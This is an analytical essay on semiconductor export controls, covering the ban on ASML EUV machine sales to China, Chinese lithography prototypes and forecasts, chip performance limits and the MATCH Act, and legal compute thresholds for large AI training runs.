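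Suppose a $250 million EUV machine exposes 100 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year. Over five years, the purchase price comes to about $60 per exposure, spread over all the chips on the wafer. Chipmakers will pay more for a machine that works faster or fits more transistors on each chip. Newer EUV machines print more wafers an hour than the first ones, so the cost per wafer has risen much less than the price of the machine, if at all.

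The $250 million price hardly matters for China, because ASML is not allowed to sell to it. China could also easily afford that price, since its main semiconductor fund is looking to invest $48 billion in its current phase, with lithography as one of several targets. Nobody outside the Chinese programme knows what an independent source would cost. It would probably cost less than ASML spent, because ASML has already shown that the method works. The failures of Canon and Nikon suggest that the cost would still be high, since both had money, experience and a commercial reason to succeed.

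### The ban since 2019

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and the Dutch government blocked a sale in 2019. Washington imposed much broader controls on chipmaking technology in 2022, and the Dutch later restricted some immersion DUV machines too. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further. ASML told Reuters in December 2025 that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

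The ban has a clearer counterfactual than most technology controls because a sale was already under way. Without the government's intervention, a Chinese factory would probably have been using EUV by the early 2020s. The ban has therefore kept the machine out of China for about seven years so far. The delay to advanced chips is harder to estimate, because chipmakers can make some of them with older machines.

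The ban has also been fairly easy to maintain. Only one company, ASML, makes EUV machines, and it makes them in one country, so no rival supplier can undercut the ban. ASML loses little by complying, because its other customers want more machines than it can build. It shipped 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, according to *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. A slump in demand would give ASML a stronger reason to oppose the ban than it has had so far.

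In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked ASML executives in a series of meetings whether one of their EUV machines could have reached China despite the ban. ASML denied having shipped any there, and the Commerce Department would not say whether it had evidence, according to the business news site Verdict. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, writes that some in the industry ridiculed the idea. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs specialists to install, calibrate and maintain it.

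ASML's denial covers only its own shipments of whole systems and components designed for them, so a customer could in principle have passed a machine on. But ASML has few customers and its engineers service the machines, so a missing one would be hard to hide and even harder to run. No public evidence supports the allegation. Smuggled components are a more serious problem because they fit in ordinary freight.

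China can also put pressure on ASML's suppliers. The *Chip Wars Update* newsletter reports that Beijing placed a German company on its export control list because the company used Chinese rare earths to make coatings for ASML. If the report is correct, the long supply chain that makes the machine hard to copy also gives China a way to interfere with its production.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

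In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor. It generated EUV light and was being tested, but it had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Former ASML engineers, some recently retired, led the work. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and on arrival recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases. According to Reuters' sources, the project could hardly have copied the machine without these engineers. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera above each desk records the process. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes that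 employs thousands of engineers.

The export ban did little to prevent any of this because it covers machines, not the knowledge of people who have worked on them. ASML limits access to EUV knowledge even among its own staff, but European privacy law restricts how far it can track people who leave. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with government support.

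The prototype's parts came from older ASML machines, from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and from Nikon and Canon. Intermediary companies sometimes concealed the buyer. Buying parts this way helps engineers learn how a machine works, but it is a poor way to build many machines because the stock of old parts is limited and nobody is replenishing it. The project's greatest weakness was optics. A Chinese institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the researchers had struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

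Reuters did not name its two main sources, and nobody has shown the machine in public. The account is still fairly believable because it includes many unflattering details. Officials who wanted to impress Washington would probably not have mentioned that the prototype grew to many times the size of ASML's machine after attempts to match its size failed.

### The claims of autumn 2026

On 9 October 2026, WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, had confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography. Reuters had described the effort before this official confirmation.

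Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by researchers from Tsinghua University, showed an EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. The company said the light source was 90 per cent domestic, produced more than 15 watts and could run for over 100 hours. Its staff said volume production was still three to five years away, according to HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷*.

Langdao showed the source unlit, and nobody outside the company has checked its figures. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares the 15 watts with about 10 watts in ASML's demonstration machines of 2007, roughly 40 watts from Cymer in 2013, and 125 to 150 watts in early versions of a later machine. It says even that last figure was far too low for volume production. Even the comparison with 2007 is generous to Langdao, because ASML's figures refer to the light that enters the rest of the machine,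 while Langdao seems to have measured at the plasma, before the collecting mirror loses some of the light. The company's specifications support this reading, because a 1,000-watt laser that converts 2 per cent of its energy gives 20 watts at the plasma.

In November another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) for a tabletop source. It uses a different kind of laser and replaces the single large collecting mirror with an array of small ones, which should be cheaper to make. The company's founder said the prototype could inspect chips for defects and help develop photoresists, according to TecnoAndroid's *EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese*. China would otherwise need foreign equipment for these jobs, which require far less light than printing chips.

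Announcements of this kind have a poor record. In March 2025 Chinese media reported claims that Huawei would begin trial production of an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed them. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, suggests that state-backed projects make such announcements because they are under pressure to show results and a publicised prototype attracts funding. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks that China may also hope to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

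### The older machine

China is further along with immersion DUV machines. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing them in July 2026, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on one unnamed source. The plan was to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, equal to about 4 and 15 per cent of the 131 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2025.

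The number of machines is uncertain. Three days after the first news, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered five machines for testing in chip factories. In September the *Financial Times* gave a target of 12 machines by the end of the year and named a different maker, Yuliangsheng, which is linked to Huawei. These may well be the same machines, since Aishengna has absorbed engineers from Yuliangsheng and the two companies share an address.

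TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, says that some Chinese DUV prototypes still depend on foreign lenses and light sources. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses Zeiss lenses, which may be second-hand, since Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. SMIC and other chipmakers are trying the machines on simpler chips but still rely on ASML for production.

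This still matters more than the light sources, because factories are now using the machines and finding their faults. SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, never got that far with its advanced models. It built a prototype DUV machine for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has sold very few. Low and colleagues quote a Chinese executive who told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". Export controls now give Chinese factories a reason to take that risk, and a wider ban on immersion machines would give them a stronger one.

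### From a prototype to a factory

A prototype only has to work once, but a production machine has to expose wafers day and night for years, with few stoppages and few defects, at a cost that the price of the chips can cover. Each exposure needs a certain dose of light, so a machine with a 15-watt source takes 20 times as long over it as one with a 300-watt source. Even if a factory received the weaker machines free of charge, it would need 20 of them to do the same work, along with the clean rooms, masks and technicians to keep them running.

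ASML itself took 16 years to get from the 2001 prototype to its first machine for volume production in 2017. In between, it shipped demonstration machines from 2006 and a fuller prototype in 2010. Most of that time went into making a working machine reliable enough to earn money.

China may not need to go that far. A government that wants chips for its armed forces or its leading AI companies can subsidise a slow and wasteful process, as Iraq's did with uranium. It might obtain useful quantities of chips some years before the machine was good enough for commercial buyers. But a subsidy would only cover the cost of low output, not increase it. A handful of poor EUV machines could supply a few military programmes, but they would make little difference to large-scale AI, which needs far more chips.

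### When China might succeed

Forecast dates for Chinese EUV machines range from 2030 to the 2040s. The forecasters also include Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis; analysts at the Swiss bank UBS; and Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss's semiconductor division, whom Kyriasoglou and Engle quote in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*. Ahn gave his forecast to The Korea Herald in April 2026. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, gave his latest forecast on a podcast in November.

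| Forecaster | Made in | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | – | Working chips from the prototype by 2030 |
| Patel | March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Ahn | April 2026 | – | One-off demonstration possible; volume machine unlikely within ten years |
| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | Commercial 7-nanometre production, 2032–2038 | Commercial 5-nanometre production, 2037–2044 |
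| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |
| Rohmund | September 2026 | – | About 15 years |
| Fouquet | November 2026 | – | Chinese chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind for lack of EUV |

The forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are forecasting different events. Low and colleagues point out that ASML's machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. If China reached that stage in 2030, as Patel expects, and then took as long as ASML did, commercial production would begin in 2043. Patel and the most pessimistic forecasters, who give dates in the 2040s, could therefore both be right. Nobody in the table expects large-scale commercial production with Chinese EUV machines before the mid-2030s.

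Fouquet's figure of 10 to 15 years measures how far Chinese chips lag behind the best ones, which keep improving, so it does not forecast a date. He gave the same figure in 2024. Either China has only kept pace since then, or the figure is a round number he repeats out of habit and is too imprecise to read closely.

Several of these people also have a stake in the answer. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 system sales to come from China. In September Fouquet warned in the *Financial Times* that too many restrictions would create "desperation" and speed up Chinese development. The next month he told investors that the chance of a major Chinese competitor was "still pretty low" (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*). The two statements are compatible, but each suited its audience. Rohmund also opposes wider controls. Ahn has no such obvious stake. He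 thinks China can demonstrate a machine long before it can manufacture with one, which fits most of the evidence.

### One company's history

Low and colleagues are the only forecasters in the table who show their calculations. They assume that China will need as long as the pioneers did, and they vary the starting year. For EUV, they count 23 years from 1997, when an American research consortium began commercial development, to 2020, when TSMC began 5-nanometre production with ASML's machines. China would reach the same point in 2038 if it started in 2015, when an industrial plan made EUV a goal, or in 2044 if it started in earnest in 2021.

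Their second method matches new machines to older ones. They think the Shenzhen prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from commercial 5-nanometre production. Adding 12 to 14 years to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. For immersion DUV, the first method gives 2032 to 2038 and the second gives 2033 to 2036.

The ranges are too narrow because they account for uncertainty about where to start counting but not about whether China will move at ASML's speed. If China moves twice as fast, the second method puts commercial EUV in 2031 or 2032. If it takes 50% longer, the method puts it between 2043 and 2046. The study describes its estimates as an anchor rather than a final forecast and says that other factors should shift them.

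China has good reasons to expect to go faster than ASML did. ASML tried xenon in its light source before turning to tin, and China can skip that and other dead ends. It has the published research, former ASML employees, old machines to take apart and, probably, stolen files. Its engineers can also use AI systems to write much of the machine's software. The state also doesn't have to persuade suppliers that EUV will be profitable. ASML's early customers bought tens of machines a year, and Low and colleagues think Chinese demand could exceed 100.

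But ASML's history shows only how long the work took a company that succeeded. Canon and Nikon also seriously tried to build a commercial EUV machine, and neither has managed it. A reader made this objection on the AI Futures Project website, arguing that the upper limit on the number of years should allow for "never". China also lacks suppliers with the decades of experience that Zeiss and Trumpf brought to the work. Its companies make less than 1 per cent of the photoresist that China uses even for older DUV processes, and one missing material can hold up an otherwise complete machine.

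SMEE's record allows a rough test of the method. ASML sold its first machine with a krypton fluoride laser, an early form of DUV, in 1991 and its first with the more advanced argon fluoride laser in 1998. SMEE sold its first krypton fluoride machine in 2011. At ASML's pace, it would have been selling argon fluoride machines by 2018, but in mid-2026 it still had no commercial sales of one, so the method would have been much too optimistic about China. However, SMEE was trying to sell to customers who could buy from ASML, while the machines that Chinese factories are now testing come from a newer group with more money and a captive market. Its engineers reportedly delivered a prototype to SMIC about three years after the company was founded, though it contained some foreign parts.

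China could also use a different light source from ASML's. A group at Tsinghua University wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator, a ring 100 to 150 metres around, and has reportedly received money for a test site. In the United States, a company called xLight is developing an accelerator source for ASML's own machines. Low and colleagues advise heavy scepticism, because an EUV machine needs much more than light, and a better source would not make the mirrors any easier to produce.

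If their range is right, the ban would have kept China from producing chips at scale with its own EUV machines for 18 to 25 years after the blocked sale. A forecast based on a single success should have a wider range, perhaps from the early 2030s to never. The later dates still seem more likely, because after seven years of effort China's best EUV machine had not yet printed a working chip.

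## Advanced chips made without EUV machines, and controls on chips

China has made advanced chips without an EUV machine. In 2022, three years after the Dutch government blocked the EUV sale, SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips printed on immersion DUV machines that ASML had supplied legally. TSMC had used the same method for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, but turned to EUV for later chips because they would have taken too many steps on immersion machines.

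### Printing a layer several times

"7 nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, not the size of any part of them. The finest lines on such a chip repeat about every 40 nanometres or less, but an immersion machine cannot print lines that repeat much more often than every 80 nanometres in a single exposure.

Factories get finer lines by repeated patterning. In the simplest version, engineers divide the pattern for one layer between two masks, with neighbouring lines on different masks. The factory prints and etches half of the lines, coats the wafer again and prints the other half in the gaps. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares this to building up a detailed picture from several coarser stencils. In another version, the factory prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film along both sides of each line and then removes the line, leaving two strips of film in its place. Repeating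 the process doubles the number of strips again.

Both versions take extra time. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. On older immersion machines, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. An immersion machine costs less than half as much as an EUV machine, so the extra machine time is probably not the most serious drawback.

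Defects are a bigger problem. If each added step leaves 99 per cent of the chips on a wafer undamaged, thirty added steps leave about 74 per cent undamaged (0.99^30), and a factory that would have had 80 good chips out of 100 has 59. If each step leaves 98 per cent undamaged, thirty steps leave only 55 per cent.

Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If a patterning step leaves 99 per cent of small chips intact, it leaves about 96 per cent of chips four times the size intact, and thirty such steps leave only 30 per cent of the larger chips. Repeated patterning is therefore a much smaller problem for phone chips than for AI chips. Accurate alignment reduces the losses, but ASML is not allowed to sell China its most accurate machines. The limit on alignment accuracy is 1.5 nanometres, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, and the best machines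 now achieve less than 1 nanometre.

### What SMIC and Huawei can produce

Published yields for SMIC are second-hand and vary widely. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of a yield of roughly 20 per cent for the largest 7-nanometre chips of Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, the American Enterprise Institute paper gives yields as low as 20 per cent and a cost 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's. A press report relayed on the SemiWiki forum put the expected yield at about 30 per cent. The only much higher figure, 60 to 70 per cent, is a rumour that Wccftech reported but distrusts.

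If the extra 40 to 50 per cent applies to the cost of a wafer, the difference in cost per working chip is much larger. With a yield of 20 per cent at SMIC and, say, 80 per cent at TSMC, each working chip would cost SMIC nearly six times as much as it would cost TSMC.

The low figures are at least consistent with each other. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, calculated in 2026 that if 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips working. Huawei's Ascend AI chips each contain two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon). For the newest, the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. By the same arithmetic, this would raise the share of working dies from 18 to 35 per cent, but it leaves less room for circuits on each die.

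Estimates of China's capacity to make advanced chips differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), put SMIC's advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. In February 2026 Nikkei reported fewer than 20,000 wafers a month for the whole of China and a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The gap may be partly due to the difference between capacity and output. Even the lower figure would be enough for millions of dies a year.

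Computing power is the more useful measure for AI. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are as follows.

| | Huawei (made largely by SMIC) | Nvidia (made by TSMC) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process in use | 113 million | 224 million |

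Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

China has not yet overcome the EUV ban by the test proposed earlier, which is whether the target can produce chips at scale. But the ban explains only part of the gap, which is a factor of about 25. The loss of EUV directly accounts for about a factor of two, the difference in transistor density, plus whatever SMIC loses to poor yields. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024. Chinese-made HBM would be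 enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

The EUV ban should matter more as the memory shortage eases. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, counting only Chinese supply for Huawei. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. One would expect this pattern when China can expand its supply of memory but not of EUV machines.

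Huawei's long-term answer is to stack processor circuits in two or more layers. It reports that a partly stacked phone chip in 2026 has 54 per cent more transistors per unit of area than its predecessor. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process with two stacked 5-nanometre dies. Export controls do not cover much of the equipment for bonding the layers. But stacks of large AI dies lose far more to defects than phone chips do and are harder to cool, and Huawei does not plan any before 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

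### The supply of older machines

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the EUV ban has worked and that sales of immersion machines are undermining it. Their evidence is mostly the scale of those sales. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of its immersion sales, which suggests they bought about 90 machines, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Each can make up to 2.4 million wafer exposures a year. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre wafers, and that the whole Chinese fleet could almost certainly print the 1.6 million AI dies that Huawei wanted in 2026.

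The last claim seems sound, because Epoch AI's 1.5 million finished chips would need about 3 million dies, though some of these came from a stock of TSMC wafers. The estimate of several million wafers is a ceiling, because it assumes that every machine runs every hour of the year and makes only advanced chips. Many machines were bought for other purposes. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The ceiling is also several times the 720,000 wafers a year implied by SemiAnalysis's capacity figure for 2026. China seems to have more immersion capacity than it can yet use for advanced chips, so a ban on new machines would take some years to have much effect.

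Fedasiuk and Torres blame the design of the rules, which depend largely on who the buyer is and what it says it will make. An unlisted company can therefore legally buy a machine for simple chips and use it for advanced ones. Chinese firms also had about two years to stock up, because Washington imposed its controls in October 2022 but the Dutch government did not extend its own to more immersion machines until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres want rules based on what a machine can do, a presumption against sales to anyone in China, and limits on servicing. ASML itself often services the machines in China, about every six months.

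### The MATCH Act and ASML's objection

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would turn much of this into law. As introduced, it would have barred sales of immersion machines to all of China and cut off servicing and spare parts for the factories of five companies, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The version that passed a House committee named three companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers are already barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so.

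The bill gives allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate text allows up to 90 more days. If negotiations fail, the United States would impose the rules itself on foreign machines that contain American technology.

The MATCH Act is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably pass too. But negotiators softened the part on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead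 of facing an outright ban.

This is a large concession because more than 300 ASML immersion machines are thought to be running in China, and refusing to sell new ones doesn't stop them. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would begin to degrade within 12 to 18 months. The bill's effect on existing machines now depends on how often officials grant permission.

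ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has also said a full ban on servicing could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. The Dutch government shares the concern and wants to decide on licences case by case. Other critics say Chinese firms could take apart and copy the scanners they already own, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

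ASML has an interest in making this argument, but it is partly right, because a wider ban would make Chinese factories more willing to try domestic machines. It is less clear that a ban would make the state try harder, since Beijing was already funding projects to build EUV and immersion machines while ASML was selling China dozens of immersion machines a year. Chinese engineers can also take apart machines China has already bought, whether or not ASML keeps selling new ones.

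The objection is also about when China will have its own machines, while the bill's supporters care about how many chips China makes before then. Low and colleagues expect commercial 7-nanometre production on Chinese immersion machines between 2032 and 2038. Even if a wider ban brought that date forward by two or three years, China would still have several years with fewer new machines than it wanted. The ban would do little good if China's existing machines could meet most of its needs during those years, which is why the servicing of those machines matters so much.

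### Limits on the chips themselves

Under the American chip rules of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The score was the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia kept its chips' processing power but slowed their links to other chips, and sold the results as the A800 and H800. CSIS counts 790,000 sold before the government closed the gap a year later. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, according to Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

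The October 2023 rules dropped the threshold for link speed and added one for processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but slightly faster memory, making it useful for running trained models. CSIS projected that China would receive 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in 2024 and 2025, as many as it expected from Huawei. That projection was probably too high, since the US government blocked the H20 for several months in 2025. Even so, each rule restricted only the features it named, so designers could still improve the others.

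In December 2025 President Trump cleared the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, for sale to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. By the end of May, officials had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

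Few of the chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce Department official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. But the approvals were large. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 879,000 of them would have provided about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Licences granted over a few months would therefore have roughly doubled the supply that US controls on machines and memory were meant to restrict.

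Congress may reverse the policy. The same defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months. It is also meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

### Why a chip limit is hard to keep

A limit on performance goes out of date because chips keep improving. When the United States issued the 2022 rules, only the largest data-centre processors on sale reached the limit of 4,800. Within days Nvidia began selling a gaming card, the RTX 4090, that scored about 5,300. The 2023 rules dropped the link-speed test and so covered the card, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. If ordinary chips score a quarter of the limit and their performance doubles every two years, they reach the limit in four years. A fixed limit therefore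 covers more buyers and more harmless uses every year, which raises enforcement costs and makes the supplying country's industry give up more sales. American officials had the same problem with limits on computer exports in the 1990s.

Raising the limit avoids this but lets the target country buy more powerful chips. The 2023 limit of 4,800 was 30 per cent of the H100's score of about 15,800, and the H100 was then the best widely sold chip. The H200 has the same score as the H100, but by late 2025 that was only 29 per cent of the score of the best chip, Nvidia's B300, which scores about 54,000 on Epoch AI's figures. The H200 decision therefore left China about as far behind the best chip as the 2023 limit had, but with access to a chip more than three times as powerful as that limit allowed. A government that wants to stay ahead can accept this, but one that wants to keep a rival below a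 fixed level of capability cannot.

The control on EUV machines has not needed this kind of revision. A chip designer can get just under a limit by slowing one part of a chip, but a machine either produces EUV light or does not. Immersion machines are more like chips. They come in many models with gradually improving accuracy, and governments have had to revise which models they control.

Chips are also easier to smuggle. CSIS left smuggled chips out of its count of China's computing power because it could not quantify them. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through a front company. It also infers from unusual revenue at two distributors that memory smuggled in 2026 could be enough for about 80,000 Ascend chips, though it calls this figure highly speculative. That is small compared with Huawei's 1.5 million chips, but about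 a third of the number that Chinese-made HBM could support.

Finished chips can also leave the United States legally and reach China later. The Chip Security Act, the third measure in the defence bill, would require a way to track or inventory exported chips. Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly unworkable, but said in December that it would require some foreign customers to install software that can locate its processors.

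### Cost, sellers and political choice

The EUV ban has held up better than the chip controls. It has kept the machines out of China since 2019, as far as anyone has shown, and no government has relaxed it. The chip controls began in 2022, and Nvidia almost immediately designed chips that fell just under their limits. The US government rewrote the rules a year later and then loosened them. The ban has been less successful at limiting China's computing power, because SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV, but the lack of EUV makes those chips fewer, weaker and more expensive.

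The high price of an EUV machine explains only a little of this. Immersion machines also cost tens of millions of dollars, and ASML makes about 90 per cent of them, yet China bought them in large numbers because governments allowed the sales.

The small number of sellers also explains little of the difference between the controls on EUV machines and those on chips. Nvidia and AMD dominate the sale of AI chips outside China, and both depend on TSMC. The United States could have refused every licence for the H200, just as the Dutch government refused one for the EUV machine. The EUV ban was easy to enforce once governments had chosen it, because only one company sells the machines.

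Political choice therefore probably explains most of the difference, though the choice was easier for EUV machines. ASML had other customers for every machine it could build, while Nvidia stood to lose a large existing business in China and lobbied to keep it.

Cost affects how well these controls work, but indirectly. EUV machines are so expensive that ASML sells only dozens a year and knows where they go, whereas Nvidia sells millions of chips. Because the cost of computing falls fast, officials also have to keep reconsidering a chip limit, and each revision gives companies another chance to lobby. Even a strict and consistent chip ban would therefore have leaked more than the EUV ban, though officials would not have approved 879,000 chips in six months under it.

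## Large AI training runs and model architectures

Large training runs are the hardest case for the view that controls last longer on expensive inputs, because training a model of a given ability takes less computing every year. A developer without enough computing power can therefore wait, while a country without EUV machines has to build its own or use older ones. Even so, governments have already passed laws that use the size of a training run as a criterion.

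### A paper anyone can copy and a run few can afford

Published architectures cost nothing to copy, which makes them poor targets for controls. Google's researchers published the transformer, which may have brought the largest single reduction in training compute in the field's history. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that, at the scale of 2017 training runs, the transformer needed about 77 times less compute than the LSTM, the previous leading design, for the same performance. A government that wanted to restrict it would have had to act before publication, when hardly anyone knew how much it would matter.

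Leading companies have since become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. They think new methods now spread mainly through employees changing companies, leaks, and independent discovery. This secrecy can slow the spread of a method by months or perhaps years, but it is a commercial choice that companies can reverse whenever they see an advantage in publishing.

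A large run is much easier to find. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Suppose an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, well below its peak. It then completes about 10^21 operations in a month, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 100,000 chips for a month or 33,000 for three months. Few organisations can buy, house and power that many. This is why Sastry and colleagues scored compute highly as something a government can see, count and withhold.

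### What the legal thresholds require

GPT-4 was the first model to exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer above this threshold must assess and reduce the model's dangers and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The EU can also classify a model on other grounds, such as benchmark results, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick. A model just under the threshold is therefore not necessarily exempt.

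American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above that size, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York then used the same number in state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above the threshold to publish a report when they release a model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

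None of these laws prohibits a large run. The closest thing to a prohibition was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

Duties of this kind are a sensible use of compute thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using these thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny but never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because training compute is only loosely related to risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends using them for registration because registration gives the government a much better view of the industry and burdens the developer of a harmless model very little. Wrongly refusing a licence would do far more harm than registering a harmless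 model.

Even the existing duties depend on companies' honesty, without the independent verification used in nuclear safeguards. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer had used or whether it had declared every training run.

### Dearer runs, cheaper capabilities

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the largest runs in 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as the largest runs did when the report appeared. Chips have become cheaper per operation, but far too slowly to offset this growth. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that training cost $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, an increase of about 2.8-fold a year.

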